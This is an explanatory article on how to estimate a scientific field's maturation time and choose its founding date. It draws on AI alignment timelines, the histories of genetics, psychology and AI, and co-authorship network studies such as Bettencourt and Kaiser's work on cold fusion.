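# Dating the founding and the maturity of a scientific field

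## What a field's maturation time is and how it is estimated

The maturation time of a scientific field is the number of years from its founding until it becomes mature, meaning dependable in some stated sense. To estimate it, someone has to choose an event that counts as the founding and a condition that counts as maturity, then find out when each occurred. People mostly do this to guess how long a young field still needs, based on how long earlier fields took. Researchers have estimated maturation times for medicine and energy technology. The question has also come up for AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend.

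In an online discussion of alignment's slow progress, one commenter estimated that major, new, intellectually demanding fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature. The commenter put alignment's age at maybe 10 to 15 years and thought it would need at least another 25 to 35 to reach even modest maturity. The commenter reasoned that founders with a compelling vision attract young researchers, who at first only add details to it, and that 20 to 30 years pass before a younger generation seriously criticises the founders or finds common ground between rival ones. The commenter could think of no case in which anyone had sped this up.

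The commenter's subtraction is wrong. By the commenter's own estimates, the field takes 30 to 40 years to mature and is 10 to 15 years old, so it has between 30 − 15 = 15 and 40 − 10 = 30 years left.

| Age of the field now | Years left if maturing takes 30 | Years left if maturing takes 35 | Years left if maturing takes 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 10 years | 20 | 25 | 30 |
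| 15 years | 15 | 20 | 25 |

The stated range of 25 to 35 years matches the top row, which describes a field only five years old. That reading has some support, since the generational account starts counting at the wave of recruits, not at the founders' first papers. But the commenter gave the age as 10 to 15, and at that age the total would have to be 40 to 45 years. A third possibility is that the two ranges have different endpoints. The 30 to 40 years is the time to "normal science" (Thomas Kuhn's term for routine research inside a shared framework), while the 25 to 35 years is the time to "maturity and applicability". An extra 5 to 10 years for turning settled science into usable methods could then close the gap. The commenter stated none of these assumptions. The words "at least" don't explain the figure either, because subtracting an age from a minimum gives another minimum, here 15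 years.

### The parts of an estimate

A household that wants to know when its new kitchen will be ready needs the same parts as the commenter did.

Maturation time is measured for a field, a body of research whose members share a problem and build on one another's work. A field is larger than a single result and smaller than a whole discipline.

Measuring a maturation time also requires a starting date. The time a building project takes depends on whether it is counted from signing the contract or from the builders' arrival, which may be months apart. For a field, the forecaster chooses a dated event to count from, called the founding event. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied the histories of ten academic fields that each aim to develop a technology, and Snodin counted from the first year in which anyone deliberately explored the technology. Alignment has several candidate dates, which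 is why the commenter gave its age as a range.

The maturity criterion is the stated condition a field must meet to count as mature, and the maturity date is the first year in which it does. The commenter's criterion was a smoothly working, multi-generational body of ideas and critiques that is no longer constrained by its founders' mistakes. Snodin and Kinniment chose a criterion that is easier to observe, which is that the field is self-sustaining and can attract money and people without depending on a particular small group of researchers or funders. A reply to the commenter gave the example of quantum physics, which is about a century old. Physicists calculate with it routinely, but in the replier's experience most professors have given up on asking what the theory implies about the world. Whether the field counts as mature therefore depends on which of those activities the criterion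 covers.

People often quote a maturation time and drop the two ends that give it meaning. Medicine has a well-known example, the claim that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, traced the number to three studies that had measured different stretches of the process:

- Balas and Boren ran from original research to implementation, and got there by adding up other people's figures for separate stages. One of those figures was itself a range of 6 to 13 years; allowing for it turns 17 years into 17 to 23.
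- Grant and colleagues followed citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborns. Three of the five advances took 17 years, and the other two took 13 and 21.
- Wratschko ran from the discovery of a drug to its sale. Morris and colleagues list that lag as 10 to 17 years with an average of 12, so here the 17 is the top of the range.

The agreement between the three is close to a coincidence. For energy, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, used another pair of endpoints, invention and widespread commercialisation, so their times can't be compared directly with any of the medical ones.

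Once the forecaster has defined the field and the start and end of its maturation, they need past cases to compare it with. The household asks its neighbours how long kitchens of a similar size took. It should include the neighbour whose builder went bankrupt halfway, because studying only the cases that succeeded is an error called survivorship bias. These kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in the reference class, for example that half the kitchens were ready within ten weeks.

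The commenter drew the base rate of 30 to 40 years for "major, new, intellectually demanding fields" from personal observation and did not list the fields, so nobody can check it without guessing which ones the commenter had in mind. Snodin and Kinniment published a list of ten fields, including fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI itself. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, with a median of 18 and none between 30 and 40. This doesn't refute the commenter's estimate, since a field can become self-sustaining long before it outgrows its founders. Snodin also warns that the two of them chose fields they knew about or could easily look up, and suggests reading every result as a statement about those ten fields. Still, defending 30 to 40 years would require a stricter criterion and a list of fields that took that long to meet it.

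Maturation time matters because if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) arrives before a line of alignment research matures, that research may come too late. For each year in which AGI might arrive, *Safety timelines* scales down the risk of catastrophe by the chance that alignment work has succeeded by then. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AGI is more than 15 years away and a 30% chance that it is more than 25 years away. Moving the lower end of the remaining time from 15 to 25 years, as the commenter's slip did, then cuts the best-case chance of finishing first from 50% to 30%. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that a strategy's impact in each scenario matters as well as the scenario's probability. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues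 that unfinished work need not be wasted, because capable AI systems could complete a partial theory and would need less judgment of their own if humans had already set the direction. One reply granted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but estimated that short timelines probably make such work 10 times less useful, since the same hours could go to testing and monitoring existing systems. If Nesov is right, the pace of human researchers matters less than the commenter assumed, and the state of the theory when AI takes over matters more.

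### Choosing the unit

The commenter estimated the maturation time of alignment as a whole. Someone who agreed on all the facts could estimate it for a single alignment technique and get a very different number.

Carbon nanotubes, cylinders of carbon atoms around a nanometre wide, are an example of this. Research on them took off after a 1991 paper by Sumio Iijima, so in 2026 the subfield is 35 years old. People often date nanotechnology, the broader discipline, to a 1959 lecture by Richard Feynman, which makes it 67. A technique within the subfield, such as a recipe for growing tubes of one chosen diameter, starts later than either and could count as finished once other laboratories can repeat it. One such recipe would not make nanotechnology mature, and it is much less clear what would, because maturity is harder to define for larger units.

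Two of Snodin and Kinniment's cases are kinds of nanotechnology. DNA nanotechnology builds tiny structures out of DNA strands. Ned Seeman worked on it more or less alone for 20 years, until the tools became good enough in the early 2000s to attract other groups and the field became self-sustaining. Atomically precise manufacturing, which aims to make objects with control over individual atoms, had still not become self-sustaining at least 31 years after its origin. A forecaster who counts nanotechnology as a single case must decide whether it matured when its first part did, in the early 2000s, or will mature only when its last part does, in which case it has no maturity date yet.

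The second rule has the same effect on any discipline. Suppose each part *i* of a discipline starts in year *s*ᵢ and matures in year *m*ᵢ. If the discipline starts with its earliest part and matures with its latest, its maturation time is max(*m*) − min(*s*), which is at least *m*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ for every part. A reference class of whole disciplines dated this way will therefore look slower than a reference class of their subfields, even though the history is identical. Averaging disciplines and subfields together gives a maturation time that represents neither group.

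A single product is smaller still and matures faster. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined in 2020 why a vaccine might take 17 months when the customary figure was 17 years. Britain and the United States authorised RNA vaccines that December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. The field of RNA vaccines took much longer to develop. Research began in earnest in the early 1990s and stalled a few years later over deadly side effects in animals. Two scientists then spent around a decade on the problem before publishing a way around it in 2005. So the pandemic doesn't refute the commenter's claim that nobody has hurried a field along, because governments and companies hurried a product whose field had already been developing for about three decades.

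A similar mismatch affects one proposal for a reference class for alignment. The idea is to trace what became of the lines of work in old grant categories from the US National Science Foundation or the defence research agency DARPA. The proposer noted that a grant resembles one sub-question of alignment more than the whole field. Applying the results to a whole field would therefore also require estimating how strongly progress on one sub-question correlates with progress on the others.

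Maturation can also be measured in effort instead of calendar time, but the boundary problem remains. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* estimates that making steam engines safe took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over about 200 years. Its entries for early inventors (100 to 300), the science of thermodynamics (500 to 1,200), safety engineering and codes (2,000 to 8,000) and boiler inspectors (10,000 to 20,000) add up to between 12,600 and 29,500, close to the stated range. The inspectors' entry doesn't match its explanation, though. It cites 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years, which would be 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, while the listed figure implies an average of only about 220 to 440 inspectors. The larger issue is whether to count inspectors at all, since they mostly applied the methods and didn't invent them. Without them, the total falls to between 2,600 and 9,500 person-years,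 a fifth to a third of what it was.

Converting person-years back into a date requires two more assumptions. The first is that a year of work produces the same amount of progress in every century. A commenter on *How Hard a Problem is Alignment* disputed this, arguing that results now spread faster, tools are better, and alignment experiments need few resources. The second is that people can do the work in parallel. If so, 600 people would finish 6,000 person-years of work in ten years. They would take considerably longer if each step had to wait for a new generation to doubt the last one, as in the generational account.

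Different parts of alignment mature at different rates. Vladimir_Nesov separates agent foundations (the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and decide) from interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model) and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if its aims are bad). Agent foundations may have no hope of practical use for decades if humans do all the work, while the other two could plausibly find uses soon. Anyone who gives a single maturation time for alignment therefore has to say which of these parts it covers.

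### The order of work

1. Fix the unit: technique, subfield or discipline, and the same size for every case.
2. Choose the kind of founding event that starts the clock.
3. Write down the maturity criterion that stops it.
4. Collect the cases, failures included.
5. Calculate the base rate, then subtract the young field's age.
6. Change each earlier choice in turn and see how far the answer moves.

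Morris and colleagues recommend the same sequence for medical research, with definitions and measures agreed before data are collected. Snodin's account of the data collection gives a practical reason. For each field, one person recorded both the year it became self-sustaining and the yearly status of 29 factors that might have helped it, such as early prototypes or funders who tolerate risk. Several years were often reasonable candidates, and Snodin worried that the recorder would lean towards one in which many factors appeared at once, building in the link the study was meant to test. Using a precise criterion to settle the year before anyone looks at the factors would remove most of that temptation.

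The last step is the easiest to skip, and it can change a decision. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British cardiovascular research between 1975 and 2005 returned 9% a year in health benefits, assuming a lag of 17 years between research and benefit. With a lag of 10 years the return is 13%, and with 25 years it is 6%. Snodin also ran such checks, dropping three of the ten fields at random and shifting the dates at which fields became self-sustaining by a few years either way. The main curve, which relates the number of favourable factors to a field's chance of becoming self-sustaining the following year, moved but kept its shape. That is not evidence that the 18-year median would also be stable under these checks.

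## Choosing the event that marks a field's beginning

Most fields have several events that could mark their beginning. Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, has at least four. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, traces it from the conferences of the early 1960s, where scientists discussed their worries about new medical techniques, to its first institutions. The Hastings Center, a research institute, opened in 1969 and the Kennedy Institute in 1971. In 1973 the University of Wisconsin started the first full medical-school programme in medical ethics. Someone who counts from the conferences makes the field about ten years older than someone who counts from the Wisconsin programme, even though both have their dates right.

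### Seven kinds of founding event

1. The first statement of the idea shows how long people have wanted something. It favours writers and popularisers, who need no laboratory. Winston Churchill predicted in a 1931 essay that people would one day grow a chicken breast without the chicken, long before anyone tried. Muehlhauser notes that advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and of molecular nanotechnology courted the public before they had done much technical work.
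2. The first deliberate work shows how long someone has been trying. It favours persistent individuals who left records, since an attempt that nobody wrote down has no date.
3. The founding paper or book shows when other people could read the idea and use it. It favours those who publish early, in a language and a journal that historians later read.
4. The first meeting shows when researchers began to know one another. It favours the organisers and the people they invited.
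5. The first laboratory or journal shows when an institution committed rooms, salaries or pages. It favours professors at universities that could spare them.
6. The naming of the field shows when people needed a word to tell it apart from its neighbours. It favours whoever coined the word that stuck.
7. The first sustained funding shows when a patron thought the field worth paying for year after year. It favours fields with military or commercial uses. DARPA funded AI in 1963, for example, and Snodin sees military or strategic motives behind the beginnings of AI, fusion power and quantum computing.

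This is the usual order, and the histories that Snodin and Kinniment compiled partly support it. In six of their eight self-sustaining fields, the first high-profile paper came after the first deliberate work and no later than the year the field became self-sustaining. The same was true in seven of the eight for a network of roughly five or more researchers in regular contact, and in seven for funding of more than $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from sources that accept a risk of failure. So deliberate work usually comes before the paper, the network and the money, but these counts don't show which of those three comes first. Individual fields also break the order, as AI did by having its name a year before its first meeting.

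Funding is an awkward starting point when maturity means that a field has become self-sustaining. Snodin regards risk-tolerant funding as almost part of the definition of a self-sustaining field, so measuring from funding may leave out most of the years in which the field struggled. Even so, the gap between funding and maturity exceeded ten years in some of the eight fields.

### Why some discoveries have no exact date

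Choosing a kind of event is harder because some kinds have no clear date. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that even a single discovery may not have one, both in a *Science* article, "Historical Structure of Scientific Discovery", and in his book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. His main example in the book's sixth chapter, "Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries", is oxygen, which has three claimants to its discovery.

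Of the men with a claim to have discovered oxygen, the Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample. He published only after others had repeatedly announced the discovery, and Kuhn leaves him out because his work had no effect on what happened next. Joseph Priestley, an English clergyman and chemist, collected the gas in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury. He first took it for nitrous oxide, then decided in 1775 that it was ordinary air containing less phlogiston (the substance chemists then thought burning bodies gave off) than usual. Antoine Lavoisier reported early in 1775 that the gas was air itself in a purer form. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a separate gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

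Each candidate date for the discovery of oxygen has a problem. Priestley held the gas in 1774, but his sample was impure, and if holding impure oxygen counts as discovering it, so does bottling air. In 1775 both Priestley and Lavoisier misidentified the gas. The year 1777 looks better, but Lavoisier still believed that oxygen gas formed when a "principle of acidity" combined with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the principle of acidity until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s. Waiting until they had dropped both ideas would put the discovery long after oxygen had become a standard chemical.

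Kuhn explains why discoveries can be hard to date. A discoverer has to recognise both that something exists and what it is. When the thing is of a new kind, working out what it is takes time, so the discovery is a process that can be dated only within limits. Leaving Scheele aside, Kuhn places the discovery of oxygen between 1774 and 1777 or shortly afterwards, and considers any more exact date arbitrary. For X-rays the limits are much closer, 8 November and 28 December 1895. When scientists have the right concepts in advance, they can recognise both things at once, as chemists could when they found new elements to fill gaps in the periodic table.

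Kuhn was writing about discoveries, so applying his argument to whole fields is an inference. It seems a safe one, because a field has even more parts that can arrive separately. Somebody has to pose the problem, several people have to treat it as a problem of its own, and they have to start building on one another's work. More archival research won't find a single year in which all of this happened. But a meeting or a publication has a date, so a forecaster can date that event precisely and admit that treating it as the beginning is a choice. Kuhn's reason for leaving out Scheele also suggests asking whether a supposed founding changed what other researchers did.

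### Genetics: 1866 or 1900

Gregor Mendel crossed pea plants between 1856 and 1863 and published the results in 1866. He found that traits missing in one generation reappeared in the next in regular proportions, but few people cited the paper. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, each published similar results and acknowledged Mendel's. William Bateson championed the work in England, suggested the word "genetics" in a 1905 letter and used it in public the next year.

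Historians disagree about how much Mendel understood. Robert Olby argued in "Mendel no Mendelian?" (1979) that Mendel was pursuing an older question, whether hybrids could give rise to new species, and did not hold the theory that geneticists later named after him. Augustine Brannigan argued in the same year that Mendel's standing as founder owed a lot to a dispute over priority among the rediscoverers. Daniel Hartl and Vítězslav Orel defended Mendel's understanding of his results in "What Did Gregor Mendel Think He Discovered?" (1992).

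1900 is a better starting date than 1866 for measuring how long genetics took to mature, even if Hartl and Orel are right about Mendel. Hardly anybody built on Mendel's paper for 34 years, so there was no field yet, and counting from 1866 would add those years to the maturation time. The earlier date is useful for studying how long a correct result can go unused.

### Experimental psychology: 1860 or 1879

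Gustav Fechner, a former physics professor in Leipzig, wanted to refute materialism by finding an equation that linked mind and body. *Fechner* (Boring, 1961) traces his programme to an idea he had in bed on the morning of 22 October 1850. Fechner thought he could measure a sensation by counting it in steps, since nobody could measure it directly. The experimenter starts from the weakest stimulus a person can detect and raises it repeatedly, each time until the person notices a difference. The number of noticeable differences gives the strength of the sensation. Fechner spent nine years on experiments and published *Elements of Psychophysics* in 1860.

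Edwin Boring, a Harvard historian of psychology, credited Fechner with founding psychophysics, the measurement of how sensation depends on physical stimuli, but called him an inadvertent founder. Fechner regarded himself as a philosopher and never tried to start an experimental science. Two of the three methods psychologists remember him for came at least partly from other people. One went back to 1700, and Karl Vierordt had first used the other in 1852. Fechner added the argument that sensation could be measured and wrote a systematic handbook for measuring it.

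The more common date is 1879, when Wilhelm Wundt set up a psychological laboratory at the University of Leipzig. The University of Basel's *The Laboratory* calls this the birth of psychology, and according to Scientific American's *The birth of experimental psychology* many people date the field from then. Green (2000), in *Institutions of Early Experimental Psychology*, gives the reasons for choosing Leipzig and then casts doubt on them. Ernst Weber and Fechner had done their measurements in laboratories decades earlier. Hermann Helmholtz's laboratory had produced research now counted as psychology, some of it by Wundt as his assistant. William James had opened a teaching laboratory at Harvard in 1874. Leipzig was chosen because its laboratory trained students, existed mainly for research that its members thought of as psychology, and was permanent, though nobody in 1879 could have known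 that it would be.

Even people close to Wundt disagreed about the year his Leipzig laboratory was founded. Cattell (1928), who had been his student and first laboratory assistant, recalled in *Science* that he had given the date as 1879 in an 1888 article he submitted to Wundt. Yet Leipzig celebrated the laboratory's fiftieth anniversary in 1926, which puts its founding in 1876. Cattell describes the laboratory as developing gradually and cites Wundt's memoir, in which it began as a private undertaking without official recognition from the university. The first research published from it was apparently a doctoral dissertation from the winter of 1879–80, which fits the 1879 date.

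Boring wrote in an earlier book that either Fechner or Wundt could be called the founder and that "It does not matter". Bunn (2010), in *The experimental psychologist's fallacy*, quotes the remark and adds that neither man wanted psychology to be an independent discipline. Choosing Wundt's laboratory (1879) over Fechner's book (1860) shortens a calculated maturation time by 19 years. The earlier date passes the test that Mendel's paper failed. Boring thought the world might conceivably have ignored Fechner's book, but researchers started using its methods immediately and argued about what they measured. The case for 1879 therefore depends on preferring institutions to publications, which is reasonable as long as the forecaster also dates every other field by its first institution.

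### Artificial intelligence: 1943, 1950 or 1956

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of idealised nerve cells, each either on or off, and showed that such networks could carry out logical operations. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, call this the first work now generally recognised as AI. That recognition came later. At the time, McCulloch and Pitts were trying to explain the nervous system.

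In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing asked whether machines could think and proposed to answer the question with a test in which a judge questions a machine and a person in writing. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, regards a report Turing wrote in 1948 as the first manifesto of artificial intelligence. Like Scheele's discovery of oxygen, the report came first but was published later, in 1968, 14 years after Turing's death.

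The date with the most official standing for artificial intelligence is 1956, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon held a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Their 1955 proposal introduced the term "artificial intelligence". Daniel Crevier says in his 1993 history of AI that people generally recognise the meeting as the official birthdate of the new science. Snodin and Kinniment describe the workshop as unifying a community that already existed. Research in the 1940s had shown similarities between neurons and digital systems, wartime codebreaking had raised hopes for computers, and small groups of researchers had begun to make contact. Many of them met in person for the first time at Dartmouth.

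The choice of date also affects who gets credit. Choosing Dartmouth credits a group of Americans and leaves out British work such as Christopher Strachey's draughts program, which was running in Manchester by 1952. Choosing 1943 credits the line of research that led to neural networks. That date probably appeals to more people today than it did in the 1980s because the leading AI systems are now neural networks, whereas programs built on hand-written rules dominated the field then.

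### How anniversaries and later success choose founders

Green uses the term origin myths for the stories of "firsts" that scientists tell about their fields. Members of a discipline teach these stories to students to instill pride in the subject, and the stories simplify the history while keeping some truth. Boring acknowledged this at the centenary of Fechner's book, when he told his audience that they were complimenting themselves by complimenting Fechner. He also said of history that "Great Men are the handles that you put on its smooth sides".

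An anniversary needs a single year, so it turns a gradual development into a date. Someone also has to organise it, which favours institutions that survived and have successors who want to celebrate. Anniversaries prompt people to write more about the date, so a forecaster who goes by the number of sources may be counting publications that celebrate it. Supporters of James and Wundt argued over whose laboratory came first, and the argument intensified in the anniversary year of Wundt's laboratory. That timing is better evidence that psychologists had already adopted Wundt's date than that everyone knows he was the primary founder, which is how *Do Half of America's Psychologists Descend from Wundt?* interprets it.

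Later success can also move a field's founding date earlier. Mendel became the founder of genetics 34 years after his paper because other people had made the subject important and then looked for whoever had studied it first. The search for precursors can continue indefinitely. Cattell finds anticipations of Fechner's law in Bernoulli and Laplace, and observations of after-images in Aristotle. He says that someone who rejected special creation could trace laboratory work back to the first experiment by an ape, or perhaps a paramecium or an electron.

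The conference now counted as the first International Congress of Genetics was a London meeting on plant hybrids in 1899, a year before anyone rediscovered Mendel's work. Its organisers could not have meant to found genetics, since Bateson had not yet suggested the word.

Hardly anyone searches for forgotten precursors of failed fields, so successful fields tend to get earlier starting dates than failed ones with a similar history. A reference class that takes its dates from textbooks will therefore make successful fields look slower to develop than they were.

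### The origin-year rule

Snodin and Kinniment dated all ten of their technologies from the "origin year", when deliberate exploration of the technology begins. This corresponds to the first deliberate work in the list of founding events, and a forecaster can look for it even in a field that never succeeded.

A reader objected in the comments that the rule seemed to treat two fields differently. Cultured meat, which Snodin and Kinniment call clean meat, was their slowest field at 63 years. They judged that it became self-sustaining in 2013, so their count starts in 1950. Genetic circuits, sets of genes engineered to work somewhat like electronic circuits, were the fastest at five years. The reader suspected that the count for cultured meat started when someone first proposed the idea, while the count for genetic circuits started at some later stage. If so, that might explain the gap between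 them.

The researchers replied that a technology's origin year is when someone starts working on it, not when someone first has the idea. They believed that Willem van Eelen, a Dutch researcher, had started to develop cultured meat in the 1950s, and as far as they knew, nobody had worked on genetic circuits until much later. Churchill's essay supports them on cultured meat, because dating the field from the idea would put its origin in 1931 or earlier.

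The reply makes the rule consistent, but the date still depends on what one man, van Eelen, did in the 1950s, and the researchers weren't sure that their published notes mentioned that work. The rule also lets a single enthusiast shift the date a lot. In Snodin's summary, advances in tissue engineering between the 1950s and the 2000s made cultured meat possible, so van Eelen began when most of the tools did not exist. Genetic circuits needed laboratory techniques from the 1970s to the 1990s, and applying the rule turned up no one who had tried to build them without those techniques. The difference between five years for genetic circuits and 63 for cultured meat may partly reflect how early somebody made a hopeless attempt.

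A stricter rule could require a published experiment, or work by a second group. Snodin mentions NASA work on cultured meat in the 1970s, and dating the field from that work would shorten the longest time in the data by at least 20 years. A looser rule that counted pure theory as exploration would make many origin dates earlier. Theoretical work done for its own sake tended to begin at least about 25 years before a field became self-sustaining, while the median gap between the origin year and that point was 18 years.

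### A procedure for dating

1. Choose one kind of event that people at the time could have recognised. "The first permanent laboratory" fails, because permanence shows only later. "The first laboratory that existed mainly for psychological research" passes.
2. Apply it to every field in the reference class, including the failures, even where a famous date is available.
3. For each field, record the earliest and the latest year that a reasonable person could defend under the rule, with the reason for each.

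One option is to date a field from the first text that sets out a problem as a line of research and that other researchers take up within ten years. This rule can take a decade to apply, but it is as easy to check for a failed field as for a successful one. Mendel's paper doesn't qualify because hardly anyone took it up in that time. For AI, McCulloch and Pitts's paper doesn't qualify because its problem was the nervous system, and Turing's 1948 report doesn't because so few people had access to it.

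| Field | Earliest year | Latest year | Years between them | Years between the disputed dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 1900, the three rediscovery papers | 1902, Bateson's *Mendel's Principles of Heredity* | 2 | 34 |
| Experimental psychology | 1860, Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* | 1874, Wundt's *Principles of Physiological Psychology* | 14 | 19 |
| Artificial intelligence | 1950, Turing's paper | 1955, the Dartmouth proposal | 5 | 13 |

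The interval for psychology is wide because Fechner's book of 1860 and Wundt's of 1874 both have a good claim to mark the field's beginning. Someone who thinks Fechner's problem was too narrow to count as psychology can start from Wundt's book, whose preface, as Cattell notes, states the aim of marking out a new field of science. More checking won't settle which year is right, so the calculation should use both. If psychology met some maturity criterion in 1920, its maturation time would be between 46 and 60 years.

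## Dating a field from its publications

Choosing between Fechner's book and Wundt's laboratory takes judgement, and well-informed people can disagree. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by using publication records. They either look for the moment when a field's authors become one connected community, or measure how the field's share of all papers rises and falls.

### When scattered authors become one community

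In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), Bettencourt and Kaiser studied nine fields, from cosmic strings to nanotechnology. For each, they built a co-authorship network, in which every author is a node and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. In *Ideas That Bind*, Kaiser and Bettencourt give an example in which Alice writes a paper with Bashir, who later writes another with Carlos. Alice and Carlos have never worked together, but they belong to the same cluster because a chain of co-authors connects them.

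Fields grow at very different speeds, so Bettencourt and Kaiser measured a field's progress by the number of authors who had published in it, N, instead of by years. They found that the total number of links, E, closely follows the formula

E = Eᵢ N^α

where Eᵢ and α are constants for field i. Each link has two ends, so the average author has 2E/N = 2Eᵢ N^(α−1) co-authors. If α is 1, this average stays the same however large the field gets. If α is above 1, the average author gains co-authors as the field grows, so the network becomes denser. In quantum computing, for example, Eᵢ is 0.38 and α is 1.22. With 171 authors the formula gives about 201 links, or 2.4 co-authors each. Doubling the authors to 342 raises the links to about 469 and the average to 2.7.

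In a sparse co-authorship network, authors form many small clusters. As the average number of co-authors rises, the clusters join up, and past a threshold the largest one absorbs the others until it contains nearly everyone. Physicists call this change percolation. To find the threshold, Bettencourt and Kaiser tracked the share of authors in the largest cluster and the sizes of the other clusters, which peak just as the largest one begins to absorb them. The number of authors at that point is the field's critical size.

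| Field | Exponent α | Rise in co-authors per author when the field doubles | Authors at the critical size | Authors by the end of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 4% | 18 | 66,629 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 9% | 61 | 14,620 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 30% | 114 | 3,410 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 13% | 157 | 4,190 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 16% | 171 | 7,518 |
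| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 16% | 228 | 2,292 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 28% | 915 | 25,022 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 28% | 1,460 | 333,990 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 21% | 6,285 | 36,984 |

The critical sizes differ by a factor of about 350, so no single number of authors marks the formation of every field. Dating a field this way requires working out its network and then finding the year in which its author count passed the critical size. Bettencourt and Kaiser give the critical sizes but not the years.

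The critical size also marks the start of the merger, when most authors are still outside the largest cluster. By Bettencourt and Kaiser's fitted formula, the largest cluster then contains a share of about 1.21 × N^(−0.46) of the authors, which is 32% for H5N1 influenza, 11% for quantum computing and 2% for sustainability science. The fit is loose, but the year in which most authors belong to one cluster probably comes after the field reaches its critical size, sometimes long after.

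They claim more broadly that all nine fields pass the threshold in the same way, as different liquids do when they boil. Their fitted values suggest that a field at this stage resembles a string of tightly knit groups, each loosely joined to the next. They call the evidence suggestive because the data near the threshold are limited and noisy for most of the fields.

### Why cold fusion stood apart

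In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, chemists at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) compared cold fusion with seven fields they considered successful.

*The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), a longer report on the same research, lists 871 papers and 1,637 authors on cold fusion up to 2005, compared with 604 papers and 1,281 authors on H5N1 influenza. Judged by size, cold fusion would be the healthier field, but the exponent relating its co-authorship links to its authors was 0.99 ± 0.02, consistent with 1. Doubling the number of authors only doubled the number of links, so the average author gained no co-authors and no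 cluster came to dominate. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of a solid proof of principle, which left researchers in small groups with little in common.

Kaiser and Bettencourt suspect that the transition can show whether a new field is a "good bet" for young scientists and policymakers. There are several reasons to be cautious about this:

- They tested one failed field, and the margin was small. The exponent for H5N1 influenza was 1.05, give or take 0.03, so its lower limit is 1.02 and cold fusion's upper limit is 1.01. The 2008 report describes both as fields without a significant increase in density, whereas the 2015 paper counts H5N1 among the fields that passed the threshold.
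- The lack of collaboration may reflect cold fusion's reputation. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that networks join up because postdoctoral researchers move between institutions every few years. Young researchers had good career reasons to avoid cold fusion after 1989, whether or not the effect was real. The network may therefore record other scientists' verdict on the field and add no independent evidence for it.
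- Large collections of unrelated work also form a dominant cluster. *Who is the best connected scientist* measured whole databases of scientific papers and found that the largest cluster filled around 80% to 90% of most of them. The 2008 report concludes that the transition is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient.

The publication counts are also inconsistent. The 2015 paper lists 86,885 publications on H5N1 influenza, up from 604 in the 2008 report. For carbon nanotubes it lists 13,500, down from 30,521, although it covers six more years. Yet each field's exponent is the same in both tables, which is hard to believe if Bettencourt and Kaiser recalculated the exponents from the new data. They don't explain why the counts changed, so the critical size of 18 authors for H5N1 deserves little weight.

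### Tests of the network method

*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) tested the method on 50 topics in condensed-matter physics. It used 189,000 papers from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers, often before journals publish them. A program sorted the papers into topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, authors began in separate groups, joined into branching chains and then formed a dense cluster, in which the average distance between authors started to fall. Another 17 topics reached only the branching-chain stage. The remaining 11 formed no large cluster (the text gives nine, but the full table lists 11).

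Graphene was one of the topics that did not develop beyond branching chains, even though research on it won the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics. Citron and Way point out that a dense cluster shows only that many research groups work with one another, which is more common in some fields than in others, so a field without one may still be well established.

The result also depends on the archive. Citron and Way repeated the analysis with Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and 27 of the 50 topics developed similarly. Work on the mechanical properties of materials had no large cluster in arXiv but a dense one in Web of Science, which covers experimental work better. The reverse was true of Bose-Einstein condensates (gases so cold that their atoms behave as one), probably because Web of Science files many of those papers under a different branch of physics.

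Analysts must also choose how long a link lasts. Bettencourt and Kaiser kept every link permanently, so two people who wrote one paper together in 1975 still counted as connected in 2005. Citron and Way tried removing links when co-authors did not work together again within two or five years. The main cluster for the Mott-Hubbard model, a theory of electrons in certain insulators, then formed much more slowly and later began to break up.

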